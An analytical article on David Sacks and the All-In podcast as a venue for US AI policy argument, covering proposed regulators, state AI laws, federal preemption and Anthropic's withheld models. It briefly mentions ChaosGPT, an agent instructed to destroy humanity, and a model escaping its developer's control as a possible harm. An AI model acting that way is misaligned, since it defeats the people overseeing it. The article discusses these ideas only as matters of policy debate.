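# David Sacks and the All-In podcast as a venue for AI policy argument

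## The podcast, its hosts and Sacks's government roles

All-In is a weekly American podcast about technology, business and politics. Four venture capitalists, Jason Calacanis, Chamath Palihapitiya, David Sacks and David Friedberg, started it in March 2020. From January 2025 to March 2026, Sacks was also President Trump's special adviser for artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, a post the press calls "AI czar". While in that post, he helped make the government's AI policy and argued for it on the podcast with his three co-hosts, friends who did not always agree with him. He still co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST).

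### The show and its hosts

In an ordinary episode the hosts discuss the week's news for an hour or more, and in some weeks they add a long interview. They promise "insider takes on business, technology, and society" on the All-In website. By the end of August 2026 they had reached episode 287. The YouTube channel had more than one million subscribers in early 2026, not counting people who listen only on Apple Podcasts or Spotify. The hosts also run a conference, the All-In Summit, which began in Miami Beach in May 2022 with roughly 700 people. It later moved to Los Angeles, where 1,950 people paid $7,500 each to attend in 2024. Trump was the main speaker at a separate one-day event in Washington in July 2025.

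Calacanis, an entrepreneur and early-stage investor, moderates. He opens the show, reads out a headline or tweet and asks each of the others in turn for their view. Palihapitiya once ran Facebook's developer platform and now heads the investment firm Social Capital; Calacanis likes to introduce him as the "dictator". Friedberg, nicknamed the "sultan of science", founded a holding company for food, farming and life-science businesses. Sacks is a partner in the venture firm Craft Ventures, a former chief operating officer of PayPal, and the host with the longest record of work for Republican candidates. In June 2024 he hosted a San Francisco fundraiser that raised about $12 million for Trump's campaign.

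The four hosts have moved closer together politically, but they are not a bloc. Basu (2026), in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda*, calls Calacanis the "political outlier" because he often criticises Trump over Iran and inflation. On AI, he mostly shares his co-hosts' belief that the technology is revolutionary. Palihapitiya is now a prominent Trump supporter, but he argued hardest of the four for government control of AI when they first seriously discussed the subject.

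### An argument over an AI regulator, spring 2023

That argument takes up about half an hour of *E124* (All-In, 2023), released on 14 April 2023. The transcript has no speaker labels, but the hosts address one another by name often enough to tell them apart, and an automated summary by Summify assigns them to the same sides.

Auto-GPT, a free program then about two weeks old, prompted the discussion. It let a language model write its own next prompt, so the model could work through a list of tasks without a person typing each step. Sacks gave the example of a friend who had asked it to plan a wine-tasting trip with children. The program found a venue with a lawn and a bocce area, then drew up a schedule and a budget.

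Palihapitiya was more alarmed. Calacanis read out a tweet in which Palihapitiya pointed out that a new drug needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a new mode of air travel from the Federal Aviation Administration and a new security from the Securities and Exchange Commission, and concluded that AI "will need such an oversight body". Palihapitiya argued that government was going to regulate AI one way or another, and that if Congress did not create a specialist agency, officials would stretch old statutes to cover AI and the Supreme Court would end up deciding. He cited Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, as a warning.

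Friedberg asked what such an agency would inspect in practice. Palihapitiya drew on his years at Facebook, where the company ran outside developers' code in a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, before allowing it onto the platform. He wanted the government to require computing hardware suppliers to do the same with AI agents. A new body of trained specialists would design the tests and judge the output. He thought this could take weeks. Under his proposal, people who ran a model offline on their own machines could do as they pleased.

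Friedberg pointed out that a malicious user would set up machines in another country rather than rent a server from Amazon, and said the model itself would fit on a hard drive. Palihapitiya replied that the United States could block traffic from places whose oversight it did not trust. Friedberg said this meant the scheme could only work by putting monitoring and firewalls across the open internet. He preferred to prohibit outcomes, such as breaking into computers or stealing data, which the law already did, and he warned that American restrictions would send talent and profits abroad. His objection was stronger against Palihapitiya's scheme than against oversight in general. It counts against inspecting every agent that anyone runs, but less against inspecting the few companies able to build the most capable models, which nobody in the exchange discussed as a separate option.

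Sacks objected mainly to the timing. He said the harms under discussion would come from a more powerful AI than the one that existed, although he added, "I believe it will be that powerful." He dismissed ChaosGPT, a version of Auto-GPT with instructions to destroy humanity, as "kind of a joke". His best argument was that AI had no accepted test comparable to a drug regulator's double-blind trial, in which neither patients nor doctors know who has received the drug. Without such a test, he argued, an agency would have no principled way to say yes or no, so development would slow to a crawl and approvals would go to people with political connections. A student with a project in a dormitory room would lose out to "the big donors". He said the country stood to lose "permissionless innovation", the freedom to write and release software without asking anyone first.

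Palihapitiya did not accept that testing was impossible. He said that a team from Google's DeepMind and a team from OpenAI, working together, would find a systematic way to agree that a model was safe. Perhaps they would, but that would have made two of the leading developers the examiners of everybody else, which is close to what Sacks feared. Sacks did not raise that objection. He returned to the college dropout who would have to learn how to sit down with regulators, and observed that no drug company consists of two people in a garage. Palihapitiya replied, fairly, that drug trials cost so much because they involve injecting compounds into people, and that testing software in a sandbox need not cost as much.

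Sacks proposed prosecuting people who misuse the tools, equipping police forces with their own AI, and relying on guardrails set by the companies' trust-and-safety teams instead of creating an agency. He qualified his support for the guardrails because he thought "trust and safety" had often been a euphemism for censorship. Calacanis reached a similar position by different reasoning. He agreed with Palihapitiya about the danger, and described a program that would build fake bank websites, test which emails fooled people and continually improve them. But he favored self-regulation modeled on Hollywood's film ratings, adopted early to keep the government out. He and Sacks then argued over which of them had thought of self-regulation first.

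Three of the four hosts opposed a new agency, but only Friedberg's objection applied regardless of timing. Sacks said it was "way too early" for regulation but left himself room to change his mind. "I'm not saying we're never going to need regulation," he told Palihapitiya.

Five weeks later, the hosts returned to the subject after Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the Senate that he favoured a new agency to license the training of AI models. According to All-In Podcast Summary's *E129* (2023), an unofficial digest of the episode, Palihapitiya again supported thoughtful oversight, while Sacks saw regulatory capture, in which established companies shape rules to protect themselves from competitors. The digest is not reliable evidence of their exact words, but the charge follows naturally from Sacks's worry in April that insiders would benefit from a licensing system, since Altman, an insider,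 was asking for one in May. A rule can benefit incumbents and still be needed, however, and this limit to the charge matters for everything Sacks said later. Drug licensing, the hosts' own example, is plausibly both good for incumbents and necessary.

### The White House post and the science council

Trump announced in December 2024 that Sacks would be his AI and crypto czar, and Sacks started the job on 20 January 2025. At first, OpenAI seemed to have the most to fear. Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI’s nightmare*, considered what Sacks, with Elon Musk as his "wingman", might mean for the company. But in May 2025 Sacks attacked Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, on the podcast.

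Sacks served as a special government employee, a category meant for temporary and part-time advisers. Senator Warren's office (2025) set out the rules in a September letter. These advisers may work for the government on no more than 130 days in any 365-day period, counting any day on which they are paid or do more than trivial work. They face looser ethics requirements than regular staff and may keep receiving pay from private employers. Sacks's job did not require Senate confirmation.

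Sacks's government status limited him to 130 days of work a year, or two and a half days a week, and allowed him to keep his outside work, including the podcast. It also allowed him to keep business interests, which became a separate dispute. The boundary between the two jobs was never very clear. It is not obvious from the 130-day rule whether an hour spent defending the president's AI policy on his own show counted as government work. The hosts joked about the overlap. Calacanis opened All-In's *Biggest LBO Ever, SPAC 2.0, Open Source AI Models* by announcing that Sacks would be calling in from a SCIF, a secure room for classified material, where he was deep in negotiations for the United States.

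The arrangement ended on 26 March 2026, when Sacks said on Bloomberg Television that he had "used up" his time, as reported in DL News' *President Trump's crypto czar is stepping down*. This was 430 days after the inauguration, and a report carried in Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) noted that this raised questions about a 130-day post. Mitchell's *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) partly explains the difference by noting that Sacks did not serve the days consecutively. The limit also applies to each 365-day period, not to a whole career, so one would need a count of the days he worked to tell whether he stayed within it.

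Reuters described Sacks that day as "joining" PCAST, which is a little misleading. As AIP, the American Institute of Physics, points out, Trump's January 2025 order re-establishing the council had already outlined the co-chairs' roles. The council gained its members in March 2026. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) lists thirteen people, including Friedberg, the investor Marc Andreessen, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Sacks shares the chair with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, so two of the four All-In hosts sit on the council. PCAST can only advise, and Sacks himself spoke of making "recommendations" on a wider range of technologies than before. His influence probably owes less to the appointment than to the direct access to Trump that Basu says he still has.

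Sacks is no longer the AI czar, and no other host has replaced him. The post was empty for six months. In September 2026 Trump said he would fill it, and Basu listed Palihapitiya among the names being discussed. On 4 October Trump chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). Clayton leads a task force that Trump calls the "Super Intelligence Force". It includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The appointment brought no obvious change in position on AI. A month earlier, Clayton had told CNBC that pausing AI development was not a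 good strategy because other countries would carry on.

### Sacks's position and its vocabulary

Sacks's view has changed little since 2023, except that it now includes a threat from China. He grants that AI carries risks but thinks that the people who warn about them exaggerate. "I think this is becoming a panic," he said in September 2026, in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026), and he left safety to the developers. According to Basu's account of the agenda Sacks helped to build, the overriding threat is that China wins the AI race. Sacks thinks regulation makes that more likely and also favours incumbents. a16z's *David Sacks* (2025), the page for his interview with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, advertises an exposure of the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies. He also fears centralised control of AI more than the models themselves.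 Fortune (2025) reports that he welcomed competition among several strong developers because it prevents an "Orwellian" outcome in which one model or faction rules the rest. A federal licence to release software, as he described it in 2023, would be a step towards such control, because officials and their friends would decide who may build.

Much of Sacks's argument depends on terms such as "AI doomer", which he applies to anyone who warns of severe harm from AI. Fortune (2026) describes the doomer mindset as the belief that unconstrained AI will be a net negative for humanity, but Sacks also applies the word to forecasts of mass unemployment. An economist can expect AI to eliminate millions of jobs and still think talk of extinction is absurd, and evidence against one forecast does little to weaken the other.

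Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good, and some of its donors fund research and advocacy on AI risk. Sacks calls such funding "propaganda money". Fortune (2025) reports that he cited as evidence a poll in which 83% of respondents in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% in the United States. The poll does not establish what caused this gap, which differences in media, politics and labour markets could explain on their own.

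Preemption means federal action that overrides state laws. It matters here because Congress has passed no broad law on AI, as NPR notes, while California and other states have passed their own measures. The AI rules that existed in 2025 were mostly state rules, so someone who believes that rules slow the country down and protect incumbents would have objected mainly to those.

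## Two 2025 episodes: AI doomers and state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. Anthropic lobbied against the provision. On 31 May, in the All-In Podcast episode *AI Doom vs Boom, EA Cult Returns, BBB Upside, US Steel*, Sacks argued at length against the company and the movement he thought was behind it. The hosts then discussed the budget bill for another 25 minutes without mentioning the AI provision.

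### Headlines and bioweapons

Calacanis opened with a forecast that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had made three days earlier. Sacks granted that there were "legitimate concerns" about where AI might lead but objected to the exaggeration. He said a claim that half of white-collar jobs would disappear within two years had "a level of specificity that I think is just unknowable" and looked like an attempt to grab headlines.

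Amodei had not made that claim. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), he said AI could wipe out half of *entry-level* white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in one to five years. The two-year figure may come from another remark in the same interview, that companies could move from using AI to help workers to using it to replace them in "as little as a couple of years or less". Amodei's forecast was still bold, and he did not show Axios how he had reached it, but its ranges made it much less specific than the version Sacks attacked.

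Sacks saw a pattern, and said Anthropic had once presented an output from its model Claude as something a bioterrorist could use. He said the resulting alarm had helped bring about Britain's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and that the output was later "discredited", though he did not say by whom. In July 2023 Anthropic described about 150 hours of testing with biosecurity experts, but it kept the dangerous answers private, so outsiders had no published output to refute. Sacks may have been thinking of a January 2024 finding by the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that chatbots had not measurably improved the attack plans of the teams it tested.

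That gives some support to his view that the threat was not imminent in 2023, but the support was weaker by the time he spoke. Nine days before the episode, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make such weapons. In October, Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) reported that leading systems outperformed human experts at virology tasks relevant to creating new pathogens. Coefficient Giving is not a neutral source, since it is the new name of Open Philanthropy, the foundation at the centre of Sacks's next argument.

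Palihapitiya offered a commercial explanation for the warnings, saying they tended to coincide with "key fundraising moments" for Anthropic. He gave no dates but said a chatbot would confirm that this was roughly accurate. Anthropic raises money so often that almost anything it says will fall near a funding round, so the coincidence proves little. Sacks did not fully accept the theory. He thought people at Anthropic "believe it all the time" and, at most, timed their press releases to suit investors.

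### The money and the network

Calacanis then showed a map of the "AI existential risk industrial complex" and said its backers had put $1.6 billion into organisations meant to scare the public. The map came from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher who has continued to write against AI alarm, for instance in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance* (2026).

Weiss-Blatt explained the $1.6 billion figure in an endnote to a December 2024 article. About nine-tenths of it comes from two sources: $665 million that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, got by converting a gift of cryptocurrency, and about $780 million that Open Philanthropy gave. The institute received its money but did not necessarily spend it on campaigns. Open Philanthropy's total includes general grants on global catastrophic risks, and some of its AI money pays for technical research. The figure is therefore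 a fair rough measure of the field's funding, but a poor measure of spending on efforts to frighten people.

The count is an even worse measure of spending on fears about jobs. Weiss-Blatt's earlier count, in Techdirt's *2023*, came to half a billion dollars and expressly left out near-term concerns "such as effects on labor market". Yet Sacks described a single campaign that had moved from bioweapons to superintelligence and "now it's the job loss". People who worry about extinction objected to his mixing the two fears. Even a later newsletter from Calacanis's other show, TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, which borrows Sacks's label, separates warnings about human extinction from "AI is coming for your job" stories. Amodei holds both worries, so they have some connection at Anthropic, but people can worry about losing their jobs without any foundation funding.

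Sacks used the map to argue that effective altruism, the Biden administration and Anthropic formed "a very tightly wound network". Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, funded Open Philanthropy, which funded many groups that Sacks called "different fronts" for the ideas of effective altruism. Holden Karnofsky, who had directed its grants, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic and Dario's sister. Two senior officials from the Biden administration now worked for Anthropic: Tarun Chhabra, who had handled technology at the National Security Council, and Elizabeth Kelly, the founding director of the government's AI Safety Institute.

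Many of these links are real. Sacks was wrong that Karnofsky still gave out Open Philanthropy's money, but Karnofsky had gone to work at Anthropic, which is if anything a closer tie. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, another large donor to AI safety work, were early investors in the company. There is also evidence from inside the movement that it influenced policy. Writing about Open Philanthropy's grants in *lukeprog's quick takes*, lukeprog credits AI safety institutes and chip export controls to "dozens of people toiling away mostly behind-the-scenes", many of them influenced by earlier writing on AI risk.

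Sacks said the network's goal was "global AI governance", by which he meant international regulation of AI and of the computing power needed to build it. His description of this goal came from what he called a quick search on "global compute governance", not from any document by Anthropic or Open Philanthropy. He then matched it to Biden's record, which included a long executive order on AI, a rule that required licences to sell advanced chips to much of the world, the AI Safety Institute and the international summits. The comparison is partly fair, but Chhabra and Kelly joined Anthropic after they had left government, so their jobs at the company cannot explain the policies they had worked on. Sacks also left out the Republican policy staff Anthropic had hired.

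The last step of Sacks's argument was the weakest. He said the greatest dystopian risk was that government would use AI "to control all of us", and that this was the only risk for which he had seen tangible evidence. His evidence was "woke AI", particularly the Google image generator that had drawn George Washington as a black man. But that tool was made by Google, not by Anthropic or the government, and a company's badly tuned product does not show that officials were planning to control the public. Sacks also cited the diversity provisions in Biden's order. Those are at least a government act, but they fall well short of the scheme he described, in which the government would select two or three favored companies and they would build its values into their AI in return.

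Sacks said he was telling this story because Republicans did not realise where the ideas came from. He said the groups and former officials behind the chip rule were trying to rebrand themselves as China hawks and needed to be "Loomered". Laura Loomer is an activist who presses Trump to dismiss people she considers disloyal. The remark was more serious than podcast banter because Sacks was a White House adviser, talking partly about people trying to influence the administration he worked for.

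Sacks repeated the argument in office and afterwards. In *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), Open Philanthropy responded that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also wanted AI's benefits. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that the network was "more fragmented and less sinister" than Sacks claimed. He added that rich donors' agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". This last point is the important one, because even if Sacks proved every link in the network, he would have shown why certain people were heard in Washington without settling whether they were right about AI.

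He was closer to them on that question than his tone suggested. He said there was "some nonzero risk" of a superintelligence beyond human control and that he thought about it all the time. He put the chance of China winning the AI race at perhaps 30% and the chance of an AI catastrophe much lower. Comparing the probabilities is not enough, because human extinction would be worse than losing a technological race. His better argument was that Biden's rules would not have prevented such a catastrophe. He said he was "all ears" if anyone worked out how to prevent one.

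Some critics also thought the hosts had accused Anthropic of wanting to pause AI. Nobody on the episode made that accusation, and it would have been false. Amodei wanted to steer AI, and he told Axios, "You can't just step in front of the train and stop it."

### Drivers, graduates and economic growth

Calacanis kept asking what would happen to people who drive for a living, and whether most of their jobs would be gone in five to ten years. Friedberg said that was the wrong way to look at it. Palihapitiya said, "I'm going to ignore your question," and moved on to Anthropic's fundraising. Calacanis said that two people had now declined to answer.

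Friedberg instead made an argument about the return on capital. If AI lets one software engineer produce twenty times as much, each dollar of that engineer's salary earns far more, so investors will put more money into software, and the extra investment creates work. Prices also fall. If an $8 latte drops to $2, people can keep their standard of living on thirty hours of work a week instead of sixty.

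This is a respectable argument, and something similar happened when farm machinery and factories arrived. But it depends on two assumptions that Friedberg did not defend. The first is that demand will grow about as fast as productivity; otherwise, twenty times the output per engineer means fewer engineers. The second is that the new investment will be spent on hiring people, even though the return is high because software can now do much of their work. Calacanis said in support that start-ups now often reach $1 million of revenue per employee, where the target was once $250,000. But this also means that a company needs only a quarter of the staff for the same revenue. It is also unclear from any of this what new occupation a fifty-year-old lorry driver would find.

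Sacks borrowed a question from Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, who had asked whether people who predicted mass job losses also believed the economy would grow by 10% a year. Sacks thought the question telling because few would say yes. But Amodei had already described to Axios a future in which "the economy grows at 10% a year" and 20% of people have no job. The disagreement was therefore over whether such growth would bring the jobs back, which Friedberg called an inevitability and Amodei doubted.

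Sacks also argued that few jobs consist of a single task. A salesperson finds customers, negotiates contracts and follows up after the sale, and AI might do some of this without replacing the person. He conceded that drivers and perhaps basic customer support were exceptions, which was the closest he came to answering Calacanis.

Palihapitiya came closest to agreeing with Amodei. He said that if a language model is a glorified autocomplete, then "new grads were our autocomplete" until now. Established companies no longer needed so many of them, which he thought was good for the companies. He advised graduates to master the tools and join a young company or start one. This is sensible advice for graduates who listen to All-In, but there are not enough start-ups to employ all the others.

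The four men did not always agree, though a transcript without speaker labels makes this easy to miss. Calacanis cited Microsoft's decision to cut 6,000 jobs while making record profits and said AI was making managers unnecessary. Sacks called this "total confirmation bias" and asked which AI agent was managing anybody. Palihapitiya agreed with Sacks about managers. Calacanis said he could not disagree more and that they would find out in the coming months who was right.

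That August, Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of apocalyptic job loss were as overhyped as artificial general intelligence (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). Three months was too soon to judge a forecast for one to five years. More useful evidence came in July 2026 from Peter McCrory, Anthropic's own head of economics, who found no significant effect of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*). Unemployment was 4.2%, and it had not risen faster among workers whose tasks Claude often automates, though hiring of young workers in the most exposed occupations had softened.

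So far, Sacks has been right about total employment and Palihapitiya about graduates. Amodei's forecast runs until 2030, so a good first year does not settle it. McCrory's work also counts against the claim that Anthropic plays up job losses for attention, since the company's chief economist published the evidence against its chief executive's forecast.

### Friedberg's doubts about the race

The most important disagreement for policy came near the end of the discussion. Friedberg said that talk of an AI race between countries was a false story, like the fear over jobs. "Who won the industrial revolution?" he asked. Factories had spread across the world and made most countries richer, and he expected AI to do the same.

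Sacks agreed that there was no finish line but said countries were still racing, as in an arms race that neither side ever wins. He argued that governments put survival ahead of prosperity, that AI would power the drones and robots of future armies, and that a six-month lead could matter while the technology was changing so quickly. Friedberg replied that countries had less reason to fight over AI because it makes things, while nuclear weapons only destroy.

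Calacanis and Friedberg then pressed Sacks to say what winning would mean. He defined it as the world running on American technology, with a market share of 80% to 90%. This commercial measure is an odd test of success for an argument about national survival. A country can sell most of the world's chips and still face a dangerous rival army, and a rival with a small market share could still build military drones. Sacks still needed the military reason for racing, because without it a delay caused by regulation would look expensive but not dangerous.

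### The ten-year moratorium

The provision in the budget bill would have applied Sacks's view to all the states at once. It would have barred them from enforcing laws that regulated AI, with some exceptions, and put no federal rules in their place. Republicans were passing the bill by reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate but is limited to budget matters. Sacks explained those limits on the May episode, when he corrected his own complaint that the bill left out certain spending cuts. The limits were also a problem for the moratorium, and senators tried to satisfy them by tying it to federal broadband funding.

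Forty state attorneys general from both parties had already asked Congress to drop the moratorium. They argued that it would remove protections against deepfakes and other harms while Congress offered nothing to replace them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to take the moratorium out.

### The "regulatory frenzy"

The hosts returned to state AI laws that autumn in a segment called "State AI regulation frenzy", a few days after California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53. Sacks counted more than a thousand AI bills in state legislatures that year and 118 laws already passed. He said legislators felt they had to do something but didn't know what, so "they're just making things up". Counts like this include laws on deepfakes and on the government's own use of software, so they overstate the regulation AI developers face.

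SB 53 replaced SB 1047, a stricter bill that would have required safety tests and that Newsom vetoed in 2024. The new law's main duties fall on frontier-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish their approach to safety, release a report with each new model and tell the state about serious incidents. The law requires disclosure but gives no official the power to approve or refuse a release, so Calacanis was wrong to take it to mean that companies would have to go to the government to release a model.

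Every host who discussed the word "safety" found it hopelessly vague. Friedberg compared the law to making every factory report on its risk of a nuclear explosion, whether or not it handled nuclear material. But the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, and it covers only a few companies. The dispute is over whether those companies are handling something dangerous, and the required reports would help settle it.

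Sacks was more measured about SB 53 than his co-hosts. He said that if the law only required reporting, it would be red tape but "it wouldn't be so bad". He objected to fifty states each having their own forms, deadlines and authorities, which would be "a trap for startups". He also saw the law as a beginning, since its author, Scott Wiener, and his allies had 17 more AI bills. The worry about fifty regimes is reasonable, but the worry about startups does not fit SB 53, which has a revenue threshold of half a billion dollars.

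Sacks most strongly criticized Colorado's SB 24-205, which passed in 2024 but is not yet in force. The law holds both the developer of an AI system and the business using it responsible for "algorithmic discrimination". Sacks imagined a loan officer who never sees an applicant's race and relies on credit ratings. In his example, if the results still disadvantaged a protected group, the state could prosecute both the lender and the developer, even though the model had given a truthful answer. He said the only way to comply would be to build a "DEI layer" into models, and that this would bring back woke AI.

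Statistical fairness and accurate prediction can conflict. But Colorado's law covers only "unlawful" differences and requires developers and users to take reasonable care, so an unequal result is not automatically a violation. Sacks pointed out that discrimination was already illegal. If so, lenders already had to avoid the outcomes he described, and the new law only made the company that built the tool share the responsibility. One can object to that, as he did, without supposing that the law was meant to make models lie. Governor Jared Polis also had doubts, and when he signed the law he asked legislators to revise it.

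Friedberg repeated his 2023 view that the law should punish harm, as it largely does already, and complained that the state laws instead gave officials a right to inspect and review. Weiss-Blatt similarly notes that attorneys general of both parties have said existing law applies to AI. Defenders of disclosure laws reply that punishment comes too late for the harms SB 53 addresses, and that ordinary criminal statutes do not require a company to reveal that its model has behaved dangerously in testing. Calacanis ended the episode by asking listeners to email him one AI harm that existing laws did not cover. Twenty minutes earlier, Sacks had listed "model autonomy" among the subjects of SB 53, and a model that escapes its developer's control without anyone intending it is a fair candidate for such a harm.

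Palihapitiya, who in 2023 had wanted government-run tests before AI agents were released, now called the state laws "really, really dumb" and asked for a complete moratorium while the federal government wrote a single set of rules. This was less of a reversal than it sounds, because he had always wanted the rules to be federal, but SB 53 requires much less of companies than his own proposal would have. He thought nobody in state government could do the job as well as the federal government or Sacks.

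His example of divided rules was car emissions, where he said California's separate standards had pushed manufacturers towards losses. Calacanis, who lived through the Los Angeles smog, considered those standards a success because they had made the air cleaner, even though they had cost money. He said that states should be free to differ, as they do on taxes and abortion, and that presidents of both parties had gathered too much power. Sacks answered that California's market is so large that its rules become everyone's rules, and that American internet companies had beaten European ones because they had a single national market. Calacanis remained "torn" because he disliked the Colorado law and could not name a safety concern that justified the others, and nobody on the show defended the laws themselves.

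### Preemption by executive order

Asked about Congress, Sacks said the moratorium had been "well intentioned" but had lacked support. He blamed Republican anger at technology companies over censorship, which was part of the reason but hardly explains the 99 votes against it. He told those Republicans that without a federal standard, Democratic states would write the rules. He said his own view did not matter much because Trump had already called for a single national standard in his July speech on AI. When Calacanis told him to come up with something good, Sacks replied, "Well, we will."

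Republican leaders tried and failed to attach preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order instead. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, told the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The order singled out Colorado's law on the ground that it might force models "to produce false results", the argument Sacks had made on the podcast about ten weeks earlier. It also assigned Sacks and Michael Kratsios to draft a bill for Congress.

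An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration still needed the courts or Congress. SB 53 took effect three weeks later.

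## The 2026 episodes: Anthropic, federal review and the September warnings

In 2026 the hosts argued less about the states and more about Anthropic. In April the company held back its best model, though no state law required it to.

### Mythos and the ninety days

Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public on security grounds. It also set up Project Glasswing, a coalition for research on software vulnerabilities whose members include the bank JP Morgan. The hosts discussed the decision to withhold Mythos for about twenty minutes on 10 April, two weeks after Sacks left the czar's post. All-In's published notes framed the question as "serious or marketing stunt?" Sacks took part, and the guest was Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. According to StationLM's *Anthropic's $30B Ramp, Mythos Doomsday, OpenClaw Ankled, Iran War Ceasefire, Israel's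 Influence*, an unofficial digest, Palihapitiya doubted Anthropic's safety claims, while Sacks's contribution was "nuanced". The digest misnames Gerstner as "Gerstenfeld", so it is more reliable for the topics discussed than for anyone's exact words.

Withholding its best product as a stunt would be expensive for Anthropic because it would lose sales. The company could perhaps afford that, since the hosts put its annualized revenue that week at $30 billion. But the White House soon took the danger seriously too. Basu reports that in May Mythos worried officials enough that they considered a 90-day government review of frontier models before release. Sacks and industry leaders warned that three months was a very long time in frontier AI and that the delay could slow American labs while China raced ahead. Trump then weakened the plan and signed an executive order on AI at the start of June.

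Basu does not say that Sacks made this argument on the podcast. Sacks's comments there that spring were more general. In episode 270, which Rude Vulture's *Venture Capitalist Says America Is “Very Fortunate” To Have Trump* quotes at length, he had just come from a meeting at the White House. He praised Trump for having no "doomer neurosis" and said that a Harris administration would have meant no data centres and the use of AI "to censor us". But he added, "That's not to say we don't support any regulation at all", and said he wanted "specific solutions for specific problems". He was also fairly warm about Anthropic. He said Trump thought its people were very smart and very left wing, which was "something we could work through", although they had tried to tell the Pentagon what to do.

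A review of models that might help people break into computers looks like a specific solution to a specific problem, so Sacks's objection must have been mostly to its length. He had a point, because ninety days is a large part of a model's commercial life when a better one appears every few months. That objection applies much less to a two-week review. The argument about China is weaker than it sounds, because a lab could keep training its next model while officials examined the finished one. China would not gain three months, though the delay in sales would cost the lab money that pays for training.

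On 29 May, while the plan was still unsettled, the hosts discussed Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI. It is uncertain whether Sacks was there. The transcript published by StationLM opens with a parody in which the Vatican thanks "Dario" for a fifty-fold return on its Anthropic shares. The guest, the investor Bill Gurley, responded seriously to the Pope's worries about work. He said that since 1891 the working week had fallen from over 60 hours to 34, and real wages had risen eight to ten times. But 1891 was also the year Pope Leo XIII published an encyclical defending workers' associations and limits on hours, and unions and labour laws account for some of the improvement that followed. Gurley's figures show that workers did well over a century of mechanisation, but not that they would have done so if the matter had been left to employers and investors.

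### The Fable episodes

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which Calacanis called a "mythos level model" with "some interesting guardrails". All four hosts discussed it later that week in the All-In Podcast episode *Anthropic's Fable Backlash, Nationalizing AI, Inflation Heats Up & California’s Broken Elections*. Calacanis said the model topped nearly every benchmark, but developers were angry about it. Anthropic now kept every prompt and output for 30 days, including, according to Summify, those of business clients whose data it had not previously stored. It had also limited the model's performance in some cases without disclosing this.

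There is a safety case for keeping records, even if a client's lawyers object, because a company cannot trace misuse through records it has deleted. Undisclosed limits are much harder to defend, because a customer who receives a poor answer cannot tell whether the model was incapable of a better one or Anthropic had restricted it. People who worry about AI risk have as much reason to object to undisclosed limits as Sacks does, since most proposals for making AI safer depend on companies being open about what their models can do.

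Within a week of the release, the government intervened and ordered Fable offline. The Information's *Why Andy Jassy Sounded the Anthropic Alarm* (2026) reports that Jassy, the head of Amazon, had raised concerns about the model before the crackdown. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and sells Anthropic's models to cloud customers, so it stood to lose money from a ban. It is also clearly not a front for effective altruism. Jassy's concerns therefore fit badly with the idea that alarm about AI comes from a network of donors, though Amazon also builds models that compete with Anthropic's.

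On 19 June the hosts discussed the national security concerns and the "judgment failures" behind the intervention, according to Shortform's summary, *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026). They argued that warnings about AI risk had helped large companies capture regulation, and that the industry should regulate itself instead. The summary calls the model Mythos, although the episode's title has Fable.

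This position is hard to reconcile with how the hosts treated Anthropic, which had been regulating itself when it withheld Mythos, put guardrails on Fable and kept records of Fable's use. The hosts had asked whether withholding Mythos was a stunt and had opened an episode with the backlash over the guardrails and records. They might reply that they meant common standards for the whole industry, not whatever one company thinks best, which would be a fair distinction. But the order is harder to fit into their view. In about two weeks the administration had weakened a plan for examining models before release and then pulled a model that customers were already using. Pulling a model is surely worse for a business than examining it before release. If there had been a review with published rules, Anthropic would at least have known beforehand what the government would not accept.

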